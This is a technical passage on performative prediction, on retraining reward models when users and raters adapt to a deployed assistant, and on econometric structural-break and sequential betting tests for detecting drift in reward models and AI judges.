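Their convergence theorem also requires two properties of the loss. The loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data, and $\gamma$-strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$. If the loss has both properties and $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

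This follows from comparing two deployed models a distance $d$ apart. The data distributions they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. By smoothness, the average gradient at any $\theta$ differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ between the two datasets. Strong convexity means that the gradient grows by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance from the minimum, so a difference of $\beta\varepsilon d$ can move the minimum by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. In the coin example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the factor equals $\varepsilon$, which is 0.2.

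Dropping any of these conditions can make retraining fail:

- **The response jumps.** Suppose the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, and no stable model exists.
- **The response is too strong.** With squared error and an outcome of $1 + \varepsilon\theta$, each round gives $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta_t$. Starting from 0, a strength of 0.5 leads to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and eventually 2. A strength of 2 leads to 1, 3, 7 and onwards without limit, even though a stable model exists at $-1$.
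- **The loss is convex but not strongly convex.** If the loss is $\beta y\theta$, the outcome is $y = \varepsilon\theta$ and $\theta$ must lie between $-1$ and 1, retraining jumps from one end of the range to the other however weak the response is.
- **The loss is not smooth.** A loss with a sharp corner can also make retraining alternate between two distant models, again for any strength of response.

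Retraining can converge to a model that is not optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Stable models are therefore close to optimal ones when the data respond only weakly to the deployed model (small $\varepsilon$). Minimising the performative risk directly can be difficult, since it may be concave even when retraining converges.

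These results assume that the developer sees the whole distribution after each deployment. With a finite sample, the guarantee requires a number of data points per round that grows as $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^m$, where $\delta$ is the desired closeness to the stable model and $m$ is the number of dimensions in the data. This makes the guarantee of little practical use for data as high-dimensional as text.

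### A simulation of loan applicants

To test retraining on a more realistic decision, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that predicts which applicants will default. They started from 18,357 records in a public credit dataset, about 45% of which were defaults. The bank used logistic regression on ten features. Applicants could alter three of them to look safer: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they held. These changes did not affect whether an applicant defaulted.

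Applicants weighed a better score against a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Their best response was to move the features they could alter from $x$ to $x - \varepsilon\theta$, so $\varepsilon$ again measures the strength of the response. Retraining converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with two features, the model converged close to the optimum when the response was weak and oscillated when it was strong.

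The theorem's condition was much stricter than this simulation required. The constants in the paper imply that $\gamma/\beta$ is at most about 0.027. Since the features have a standard deviation of 1, the theorem covers only applicants who move a feature by less than 0.027 standard deviations for each unit of the bank's coefficient. Of the strengths that Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 met the condition. A variant that takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting the model completely also converged at small strengths, although none of those strengths met the condition for that method. A developer whose system fails the condition therefore cannot conclude that retraining will diverge.

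However, the applicants' behaviour followed a formula, and real responses may be less regular. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the data that followed each one. Such a study could be expensive or unethical, and would cover only the models deployed.

### Policies that act over time

A policy differs from a forecast because its actions can affect which situations come next. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) models deployment as changing both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The value $V_{\pi'}^{\pi}$ is what the system earns by following policy $\pi$ after everyone has adapted to policy $\pi'$. An optimal policy maximises $V_{\pi}^{\pi}$, the value earned when the world has adapted to the policy in use. A stable policy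 is the best response to the world it produces.

The smallest example has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $p$, the reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon p$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon p$ for $b$. For the writing assistant, $a$ could be a hedged draft and $b$ a confident one, if readers value confidence more when the assistant sometimes hedges.

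Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. A policy that hedges a quarter of the time gets a reward of 0.45 on hedged drafts and 0.55 on confident ones, for an average of 0.525. A learner that treats these rewards as fixed will stop hedging, because confident drafts get the higher reward. Readers then adapt, which lowers the reward for confident drafts to 0.5, and the policy is stable at that lower value.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the learner's objective includes a strong enough penalty. The penalty applies to the policy's occupancy measure $d$, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. In each round, the learner maximises

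$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward after the last deployment, and $d$ must be achievable under the transitions after that deployment. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions. It also assumes that when the occupancy measure changes by one unit, rewards change by at most $\varepsilon_r$ and transitions by at most $\varepsilon_p$. The sufficient condition is

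$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\rho)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $\rho$ is the discount factor. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, $\lambda$ would have to be about 2 million. If each step pays at most 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so a penalty of that size would leave the reward with almost no influence on the policy. The result establishes that a stable solution to the penalised problem is reachable, but the condition is too demanding to guide the choice of a penalty in practice.

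Much smaller penalties worked in the experiments. A learner steered an actor across a grid while other agents could overrule its moves for a small loss of reward. These agents responded to each new policy according to a formula with a parameter that set how abruptly their behaviour changed. When the parameter was 200, retraining with $\lambda = 1$ failed to converge. When it was 10, retraining converged only if $\lambda$ was large enough. The theorem does not apply directly to the KL penalty in RLHF, because that penalty restrains the policy by keeping it near its starting point.

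If the learner has only samples, it also needs the deployed policy to have taken the actions that the next policy should favour. A writing assistant that has stopped hedging may not meet this condition if the next policy should hedge.

### Accurate predictions that steer outcomes

Many decisions violate the assumption that similar models produce similar data. For example, a school may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. A tiny change in the prediction can then change whether a pupil gets help, and so whether they graduate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is possible even in such cases. The proof requires that predictions affect outcomes but not features, and that outcomes lie in a bounded range.

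Accuracy here means calibration, so among the cases with a forecast of 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. A stricter form, multicalibration, requires this within many subgroups. Perdomo obtains such a predictor from an algorithm that forecasts one case at a time and corrects for its past errors. The final predictor picks one of the algorithm's earlier rules at random for each new case. Its calibration error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to a set of alternative models is stable against them, meaning none of them would better fit the data that result from deploying it.

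But calibrated predictions can be almost useless. Suppose an event happens with probability $p + 0.01$ when the forecast $p$ is at most one half, and with probability $p - 0.01$ when it is higher. No forecast equals the probability it produces, but a predictor that switches at random between 50% and very slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting, because its forecasts give almost no information about whether the event will happen. Forecasting 0% would lower the event's probability to 1% and the expected squared error to 0.01.

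Perdomo connects this problem to the Lucas critique. A developer who looks only at data from the present predictor finds nothing to correct and no sign that another predictor would have made outcomes far more predictable. To find a better one, the developer has to know how outcomes depend on the forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the developer may be unable to learn this from a single deployed model's data, because the model always gave cases with the same features the same forecast. Sargent's two theories of money were indistinguishable for a similar reason. One approach Kehrenberg and colleagues describe is to deploy a range of models deliberately, use the results to estimate the distribution map, and then optimise against the estimate. The result depends on whether the developer chose a realistic form for the map.

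### Frozen reward models and adaptive people

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe training against frozen reward models as part of a wider problem in AI development. They argue that developers train and test systems against targets that do not react, then release them among people, institutions and other AI systems that do.

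**Endogenous non-stationarity** is a change in transitions or rewards that occurs because others adapt to the deployed policy. It is written as $P_\pi \ne P$ for transitions or $R_\pi \ne R$ for rewards, where the subscript marks dependence on the policy $\pi$. Examples include readers learning to distrust a confident tone and users bringing harder requests because the assistant sounds authoritative. The definition excludes seasonal changes in demand and losses of reward-model accuracy that come only from unfamiliar outputs, because neither results from people adapting to the policy.

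Trivedi and colleagues also describe a self-undermining policy, for which the changes that most improve performance on historical data reduce performance after deployment. Formally, the gradients of the two performance measures point in opposing directions:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0.$$

They prove that this happens if other people's adaptations harm the system more than the change directly benefits it. The frozen reward model still scores the writing assistant's drafts higher for extra confidence after readers have learned to discount that confidence. If readers also begin to distrust drafts that deserve trust, the assistant becomes less useful as its score rises.

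Whether adaptation does harm is an empirical question, but the paper's proof assumes an answer. In the coin example, adaptation helps because the forecasts make the coin more predictable. The static fit's expected loss falls from 0.21 on the original tosses to 0.194 after deployment. The paper supports its wider claim with other researchers' findings, including cases of lost skills and revised institutional rules, and calls for tests in which the other participants adapt to the system.

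### Retraining a reward model

To apply the framework to RLHF, let $\theta$ be the reward model and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the comparisons a developer would collect after training a policy on $\theta$ and releasing it. Input shift, output shift and judgement shift can all make $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ differ from the old comparisons.

The writing assistant shows how retraining might go. As before, draft quality has a variance of 4, and tone equals quality plus noise. The noise variance was 1 in the original data, so the first reward model puts a weight of 0.8 on tone. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that rewarding tone makes it less informative, so that a policy trained on weight $w$ has a noise variance of $1 + 3.75w$. A weight of 0.8 then raises the variance to 4, as in the earlier example. If raters have fully adapted, the next reward model learns a weight of

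$$w_{t+1} = \frac{4}{4 + (1 + 3.75\,w_t)}.$$

The weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5, rises to 0.58, falls to 0.56 and settles at about 0.563. The first retraining overshoots because it corrects for the noise that the old weight caused, but the new, lower weight causes less noise.

| Reward model | Weight on tone | Mean squared error in judging quality |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.8 | 2.72 |
| Stable after retraining | 0.563 | 1.75 |
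| Optimal | 0.509 | 1.72 |

The error was 0.8 before the release, so retraining reverses about half of the increase. The optimal model does only slightly better. It relies on tone slightly less than its own data would justify, which reduces the policy's incentive to distort tone.

These figures depend on raters noticing the change. If they continue to weight tone at 0.8, the reward model learns the same weight from the new comparisons. It is then stable immediately, in the sense that it predicts the raters' choices as well as before, but its error in judging quality remains 2.72. Stability is relative to the labels, so a developer who sees validation accuracy recover after retraining still needs an independent check of whether the answers are good.

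Optimality also needs to be interpreted carefully, because a reward model's usual loss measures how well it predicts which answer a rater will prefer. One way to make that loss very small is to train a policy whose answers vary so much in quality that the better one is always obvious, but the developer wants the answers to be good. Perdomo notes that a loss can instead reward the outcomes one wants to bring about. For RLHF, that would mean scoring each reward model by the quality of the policy it produces. Performative reinforcement learning is closer to this aim because it compares policies by the value they achieve after the world has adapted to them.

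The convergence theorem does not apply to large neural networks, because it requires a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters. The data may also change greatly in response to small changes in the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments suggest that two reward models with similar accuracy may lead to quite different policies. Experiments can show whether retraining real reward models works anyway.

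Another mismatch, which is easier to repair, is that the distribution map can depend on every parameter of the model, even though users never see the parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions of performative prediction in which people respond only to the model's outputs, so two models that behave identically produce the same data. This assumption is more natural for a reward model, because its parameters affect readers only through the policy.

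### People who remember earlier models

In the basic framework, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before it. Under this assumption, if a company restored last year's writing assistant, readers would behave as they did last year, with the same trust in a confident tone. The framework also leaves out changes unrelated to the model, such as new users arriving in exam season. Identifying which changes a deployment caused is a separate statistical problem.

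The survey describes a variant with memory, which Brown and colleagues proposed. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which today's data depends on both the current model and yesterday's data:

$$Q_t = \mathrm{Tr}(\theta_t, Q_{t-1}).$$

A model and a distribution are now stable together when the model is the best fit to the distribution and the distribution no longer changes while the model stays in use.

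In one simple version, a fraction $k$ of the old distribution remains after each step and the rest responds to the current model:

$$Q_t = k\,Q_{t-1} + (1-k)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t).$$

Suppose that half of the coin's old behaviour persists in this way. Retraining after every step now takes $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.22, then 0.232, then 0.239. It still approaches the stable value of 0.25, but each round removes only 40% of the gap instead of 80%. Getting within 0.001 of the stable value takes eight rounds instead of three.

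This kind of memory delays the result without changing it, because the influence of old models fades. If the company kept one assistant in use for long enough, readers would end up with the same beliefs whatever they had used before. But a reader who once sent a legal letter with a serious mistake may distrust every later version of the assistant, even a much better one. The long-run distribution then depends on the order of the releases, and a model that would have been stable with new users may not be stable with these readers.

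In another version of performative prediction, part of the population responds to the newest model, another part to the one before it, and so on. If a company releases updates faster than its users adjust, its latest comparisons will mix reactions to several versions of the assistant. A reward model fitted to those comparisons may not match how people will judge the current version once they know it well.

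## Statistical tests for a structural break

A company that suspects its reward model is out of date can ask raters to compare pairs of new drafts and measure how often they prefer the one the model scores higher. This rate varies from batch to batch by chance. Economists have developed tests to distinguish this variation from a structural break, a lasting change in the parameters of a statistical relation.

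For the writing assistant, let $d_t$ be 1 if the rater rejects the draft that the frozen reward model scores higher in comparison $t$, and 0 otherwise. The average of $d_t$ is the rate at which fresh human judgements disagree with the reward model, or one minus the agreement rate. Counting disagreements works better here than subtracting the predicted probability that the first draft wins from the actual result, because those signed errors average zero when the drafts appear in random order, even when the scores are worthless.

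### A release on a known date

Suppose raters agree with the reward model in 75% of 1,000 fresh comparisons before a release and in 70% of 1,000 after it. If the true rate had stayed at the pooled value of 72.5%, the difference between two such samples would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.725 \times 0.275 \times \tfrac{2}{1000}} \approx 0.020.$$

The five-point fall is therefore about 2.5 standard errors ($z \approx 2.5$). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1.2% of the time.

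The economist Gregory Chow published a more general version of this comparison in 1960. It works for any regression, so the gap can depend on the kind of request, the length of the drafts or anything else the company records. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets out the calculation. Fit one regression to all $n$ observations and add up the squared errors to get $SSE$. Then fit the regression separately before and after the date $T_1$, and add up the squared errors from both fits to get $SSE(T_1)$. Two separate fits always do at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain:

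$$F(T_1) = \frac{\big(SSE - SSE(T_1)\big)/k}{SSE(T_1)/(n-m)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of coefficients that may change at the break and $m$ is the total number in the split model.

In the audit, each regression is an average, so $k=1$ and $m=2$. Splitting the sample lowers the sum of squared errors from 398.75 to 397.5, which gives $F \approx 6.3$, the square of the $z$ above. This exceeds the 5% critical value of about 3.8, so the company would conclude that agreement has changed.

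This conclusion assumes that all 2,000 verdicts are independent. If the company hires a different group of 20 raters for each period, and verdicts from the same rater have a correlation of only 0.02, the variance of each average nearly doubles and $z$ drops to about 1.8. Hansen prefers the related Wald test, which can allow for unequal or correlated errors.

### An unknown date

Readers may start to distrust a confident tone months after a release, on a date nobody records. The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") test suits such cases because it needs no candidate date. It predicts each observation from all the earlier ones, divides the error by its standard deviation, and keeps a running total. Without a break, the total fluctuates around zero. After a break, the errors tend to have the same sign, so the total drifts away from zero and may cross a boundary. At the 5% level, the usual boundary rises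 linearly from $0.948\sqrt{n}$ to three times that value.

The CUSUM boundary reaches about 127 by the last of the 2,000 audit comparisons. The five-point fall would bring the running total of prediction errors to only about 78 on average, so CUSUM would usually miss a change that Chow's test detects. One reason is that the predictions gradually adjust to the new disagreement rate, which shrinks the later errors.

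The Quandt–Andrews test instead calculates Chow's $F$ at every plausible date and keeps the largest value. It usually leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample, where one of the two fits would have too few observations. Trying many dates makes a large $F$ more likely by chance, so the critical value has to be higher. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives 8.68 for one coefficient at the 5% level, compared with about 3.8 for a single date. For two coefficients, the critical value of $kF$ is 11.72 instead of about 6.

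If the largest $F$ in the audit is the 6.3 at the release date, a company that didn't know this date could not reject the hypothesis of no change, because $F$ would have to reach 8.68. With the same five-point fall, that would take about 1,400 comparisons in each period instead of 1,000.

The test is also weak for breaks near the end of the sample, where a recent release falls. Hansen describes a separate test for this case, also by Andrews. It compares a statistic for the latest observations with the same statistic for every earlier window of equal length. The p-value is the share of earlier windows whose statistic is at least as extreme.

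Changes in the inputs can cause a different error because Andrews's critical values assume that the distribution of the regression's inputs stays the same. Hansen explained in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models* that without this assumption, the test cannot properly distinguish a changed relation from changed inputs. His remedy, the fixed regressor bootstrap, keeps the observed inputs, simulates outcomes without a break at least 1,000 times, and recalculates the largest statistic each time. The p-value is the share of simulated maxima at least as large as the one from the real data.

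The bootstrap correction can make a significant result insignificant. Hansen found a maximum Wald statistic of 27 for a seven-coefficient model of US economic growth. The p-value was 0.008 under the standard theory and 0.106 under the bootstrap.

For the writing assistant, input shift can also change the average agreement rate directly. Suppose the reward model agrees with raters on 80% of emails and 70% of legal letters. If letters rise from half of the comparisons to nine-tenths, overall agreement falls from 75% to 71%, even though the rate for each type stays the same. The company can avoid this by weighting the results to a fixed mix of requests.

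### Several breaks

An assistant may go through several releases in a year, and their effects can offset each other. For instance, agreement might be 75% in 1,000 comparisons before a release, 70% in the next 500, and 75% in the 500 after a second release. Comparing all the data before the first release with all the data after it gives a $z$ of only about 1.3. When the release dates are known, one regression can include a shift for each release and test jointly whether all the shifts are zero, as Stata's manual describes.

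The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for finding several breaks at unknown dates. One approach chooses all the dates together to minimise the total squared error. Trying every combination of three dates would take a number of regressions proportional to $n^3$, but Bai and Perron's algorithm keeps the work proportional to $n^2$ for any number of breaks. A simpler approach finds one break, splits the sample there and tests each part again. This can work because a search for one break in a large sample with two will find one of the true dates.

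The estimated date of a break may be very imprecise. Hansen dated a fall in the variability of US growth to 1983. One method gave a 90% confidence interval covering three quarters of that year, while a method designed to remain reliable for smaller breaks gave late 1980 to late 1993. If an interval for the writing assistant covers three releases, the company cannot tell from the test which release coincided with the break.

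Once the company has estimated the date of the break, it must decide how much older data to keep for retraining. Including some comparisons from before the break can reduce random error but adds some bias. Hansen recommends using only the data from after the estimated break, because more complicated rules did little better in simulations.

### Looking every week

Each test described so far is run once. A company that runs a 5% test on a separate batch of comparisons every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing changes. If it instead reruns a one-shot test on all its accumulated data whenever more arrive, the test will eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one, as Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) explain in *Monitoring Structural Change*.

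Chu and colleagues' solution starts with a historical sample from a stable period and sets a boundary for all later checks. The boundary rises over time to keep the total chance of a false alarm near a chosen level, such as 5%, however long monitoring lasts. One of their procedures adds up prediction errors, as CUSUM does, and the other tracks how far re-estimated coefficients move from their historical values. In their simulations, the false-alarm rate stayed under control, and detection time depended on the size of the change, the noise in the data and when the break came.

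### Tests by betting

More recent methods control false alarms by turning the test into a series of bets. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $c$ dollars is then at most $1/c$. A company that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches \$20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often it checks.

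Suppose the company knows that the disagreement rate was 25% and wants to detect a rise to 30%. A suitable bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2 after a disagreement and by 0.933 after an agreement. At the old rate, the average multiplier is $0.25 \times 1.2 + 0.75 \times 0.933 = 1$, so the bet is fair. At the new rate, wealth typically grows by about 0.64% per comparison and reaches \$20 after roughly 470 comparisons.

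However, the gambler usually loses money before the change. After 1,000 comparisons at the old rate, the \$1 has typically shrunk to \$0.002, so detection takes about 1,430 further comparisons instead of 470.

In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that this delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period. Their method starts a new bet at every observation and combines the bets, so that losses from before the change do not cancel gains made after it. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length. In one simulation with a late change, the new method detected the change about 350 times faster.

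A looser guarantee sets the average run length, which is how long the monitor runs on average before a false alarm. It suits a company that can tolerate occasional false alarms. But the average can mislead, because a monitor that often stops too early can still have a long average if its other runs are very long.

The gambler in the example has to know the old disagreement rate. A conformal test martingale removes this requirement. It ranks each new observation by how unusual it is among those seen so far, measured for instance by the reward model's prediction error. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the gambler can bet on the ranks. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposed using the gambler's wealth to decide when to retrain a model.

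The WATCH method runs two such bets, one using only the inputs and the other using prediction errors after reweighting the old data to match the new inputs. An alarm from only the second bet suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. On a dataset of medical spending, WATCH took 116 observations on average to detect such a change, compared with 537 for a method that tracked a measure of prediction failure under a comparable guarantee.

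For a reward model, the inputs would be the request and both drafts, and the label would be the rater's choice. An alarm from the errors alone would point to judgement shift. If the inputs also trigger an alarm, WATCH attributes the problem to them. A new release usually changes the drafts, so WATCH could mistake a judgement shift that arrived at the same time for an input shift. Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular data and images, where this difficulty may be less common.

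### Monitoring reward models and AI judges

Developers have begun to track these gaps during training when an answer key or other independent check is available. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model using an AI judge's probability that each answer was correct as the reward. It checked the rewards against an answer key on all 25,600 samples in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to exploit the judge.

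*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) retested a frozen critic (a model that scores answers during training) on 1,024 new answers at each of a series of steps. It tested for a trend in how well the critic ranked good answers above bad ones, rather than reacting to single low values. Ranking accuracy declined significantly in only one run, in which the policy had almost stopped finishing its answers and accuracy fell from 0.968 to 0.932. In the healthy runs, ranking stayed stable, but the best cut-off between good and bad scores moved between 0.33 and 0.64. A developer using a fixed cut-off would therefore reward the wrong share of answers even though the critic still ranked them well.

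An AI judge can also change while the system it judges stays the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies companies that use a strong language model to monitor their product. When scores fall, the product may have gotten worse or the provider may have updated the judge. To tell which, Li set aside 200 old outputs with fixed human labels and had the current judge rescore one of them after every five new items. Changes in the product cannot affect these old outputs, so if their scores shift, the judge has changed.

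Li ran betting tests on simulated streams of 1,200 items, in which any change came after the first 300. The tests detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. When the chatbot streams contained no change, the betting test raised false alarms in 3% of them, while a rolling-window z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, did so in 75%.

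The monitor's accuracy depended on the number of old outputs. On chatbot answers, with only 50 old outputs and one rescored after every 20 new items, the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the product. The altered scores triggered the product alarm before the old outputs provided enough evidence that the judge had changed.

A frozen reward model always gives an old draft the same score, so rescoring the draft can't show whether raters' judgments have changed. The company can reverse Li's design by keeping the pairs fixed and asking current raters to judge them again. Any change in the verdicts beyond ordinary inconsistency then reflects a change in the raters. The company can measure that inconsistency by having raters judge the same pairs twice in one week.

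### Changes that cancel out

Suppose the audit contains 500 emails and 500 legal letters from before the release, and the same numbers from after it. Readers have started to distrust confident emails, so the reward model's scores match their judgments less often. Meanwhile, a new checklist for judging legal letters has brought raters' judgments closer to the model's scores.

| Kind of request | Agreement before | Agreement after | $z$ |
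|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 80% | 70% | −3.7 |
| Legal letters | 70% | 80% | +3.7 |
| All requests | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The overall test finds no change, although the change within each half is a stronger signal than the five-point fall in the original audit. In a regression where $x$ is $+1$ for emails and $-1$ for letters, the agreement rate is $0.75 + 0.05x$ before the release and $0.75 - 0.05x$ after it. The slope reverses, but $x$ averages zero, so the average agreement rate stays at $0.75$.

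This is a slope shift, a change in how strongly one variable responds to another while the averages stay the same. A location shift changes the average itself. If agreement had fallen by ten points on both emails and letters, the overall test would have given a $z$ of about 4.9 without separating the two.

Chow's test can detect the reversal if the company includes the kind of request in the regression. The regression then has two coefficients, and the test gives $kF \approx 27$, far above even the critical value of 11.72 for an unknown break date. But the company has to think of the right way to divide the requests in advance. With 20 kinds of request and 50 comparisons of each in both periods, the same ten-point change gives a $z$ of only about 1.2 for any one kind. Testing all 20 at the 5% level would also produce one false alarm on average.

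Li found a similar problem when a simulated product became worse on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the change at any of three sampling rates, while separate monitors for each topic did. Data from the other topics diluted the decline enough to hide it, even though none of those topics had improved.

The econometrician David Hendry argued that this asymmetry between location and slope shifts is general. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, considers a model that predicts each value of a series from the one before. If the series has mean $\mu$ and slope $\pi$, and these change to $\mu^*$ and $\pi^*$, the next forecast error is

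$$(1-\pi^*)(\mu^*-\mu) + (\pi^*-\pi)(y_T-\mu) + \varepsilon_{T+1},$$

leaving aside errors in estimating the model. The first term comes from the location shift and pushes forecasts in a consistent direction, so its effect quickly builds up. The slope shift enters through the second term, which is positive or negative depending on whether the latest value $y_T$ lies above or below its mean. These errors average zero and look much like ordinary noise.

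Hendry tested how easily economists could detect a pure slope shift. He simulated two variables that each depended on the previous values of both, with 120 observations and a break at the midpoint. Both variables kept a mean of zero, but the coefficients changed from

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & -0.20 \\ -0.20 & -0.25 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{to}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.20 \\ 0.20 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

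Every coefficient except one changed sign. Hendry repeated the simulation 1,000 times and applied versions of Chow's test that track the squared errors as the sample grows. He used the critical values for a known date, which make detection as easy as possible for that test, but even at the most favourable date it detected the break less than 25% of the time. Without a break, the false-alarm rates were close to their intended levels, so the test was working properly.

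The small sample explains part of this result. If the company had only 120 comparisons instead of 2,000, the same reversal between emails and letters would give a $kF$ of about 1.6 instead of 27, and the two-coefficient test would miss it too. A company that can collect thousands of labels is better placed to detect a break than an economist with 30 years of quarterly data, provided it knows which slopes to test.

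Hendry used the asymmetry to argue that the Lucas critique does not explain most forecast failures, but he warned that undetected slope shifts could be hazardous for government policy. When he fitted one model to the whole simulated sample, its predicted responses sometimes had the pre-break sign and sometimes the post-break sign.

### Why the weights matter in training

The same danger applies to a policy trained on a reward model, because training depends on how the score differs between drafts. An error in the weight on tone therefore changes which drafts the policy learns to write.

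The size of this effect follows from the KL-penalised objective, whose optimal policy multiplies each draft's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reward model gives confident tone a weight of 0.8, readers now give it 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1 (an illustrative value). For two drafts that differ by one unit of confidence, the odds favouring the more confident one will be $e^{0.3/0.1} \approx 20$ times too high. Yet average agreement between raters and the reward model may barely change if they still usually choose the same draft, or if agreement has improved elsewhere.

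Output shift has a similar effect. Ackermann and colleagues prove that when the reward model's parameters suit only the old policy's outputs, the estimated policy gradient (the direction in which training moves the policy) is also wrong.

Hendry thought hidden slope shifts would often become detectable when governments acted, because a new government policy usually changes averages. Comparisons between drafts from the same release lack this advantage because any added confidence cancels out, but the company can restore it by comparing new drafts with old ones.

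For example, suppose the new drafts sound two units more confident and are otherwise equal. With a weight of 0.8 on tone, the reward model predicts that readers will choose the new draft 83% of the time. Readers whose weight has fallen to 0.5 will choose it 73% of the time. The error in the weight now produces a ten-point gap between predicted and actual choices, always in the same direction, so the slope shift has become a location shift that a simple test can detect.

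### What the tests require

All of these tests need fresh labels, because the reward model's scores cannot show whether people still agree with it. Changes in the scores are easier to monitor and can still give a warning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among several scoring models, and outputs with high scores but weak independent support.

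The company should also compare all the fresh labels with the same version of the reward model, give raters the same instructions each time, and have them rejudge a fixed set of pairs. If the instructions change along with the assistant, either change may have moved the gap.

Finally, the company needs a record of deployment dates, because a test for a break has a lower critical value when the date is known. The record should cover more than new versions of the policy. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift may also come from users' prompts, search systems, tools, user feedback or refusal rules. Even a break on the day of a release may have another cause, and economists use the concept of super exogeneity to investigate that possibility.

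### When the raters have changed

Suppose the company replaced its contractors with professional editors in the month of the release. Agreement then falls from 75% to 70%, and Chow's test correctly detects a change in the gap. The test cannot show whether the drafts changed or the editors have different standards. Having both groups judge the same pairs for a few weeks would measure how much their standards differ.

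Changes within the same group of raters are harder to interpret, because different causes can produce the same fall in agreement with the reward model. Raters who use the assistant every day may learn to discount its confident tone, and their disagreement is then a good reason to retrain the reward model. Or they may grow so used to the assistant's style that they stop checking the facts. Their ratings would then become less accurate, and retraining on them would make the reward model worse.

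A series can also stay flat when there is a problem. If raters keep trusting tone after it has become less reliable, as in the earlier retraining example, they make the same mistake as the reward model, so the tests will find no break.

Asking raters to judge old pairs again can show that their standards have changed, but not whether the new standards are better. Li notes a similar limit for fixed human labels. If the meaning of "helpful" changes, an AI judge may disagree with the old labels because they are out of date. To find out whose judgement is more accurate, the company needs drafts whose quality it knows from another source, such as legal letters in which a lawyer has checked every point of law.

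## Telling whether the deployed policy caused the break

If agreement between raters and the reward model falls in the same week as a release and a run of newspaper stories about unreliable chatbots, a break test can't show which one caused the drop. The cause matters because drift that the policy causes may return with the next release.

### Super exogeneity

In 1983 the econometricians Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced the concept of super exogeneity for this problem. An input is super exogenous for a relation if economists can estimate the relation without modelling the process that generates the input, and the relation stays constant when that process changes.

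Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, show how Lucas's argument makes this fail. People respond to the level of the input they expect, $m_t$, while the economist's equation uses the actual value, $z_t$. In simplified form, the fitted relation is then

$$E[y_t \mid z_t] = a + (b-c)\,m_t + c\,z_t,$$

where $b$ is the effect of a change in the expected level and $c$ is the effect of a departure from it. If $b=c$, the expected level drops out. Otherwise, any change in $m_t$ moves the intercept.

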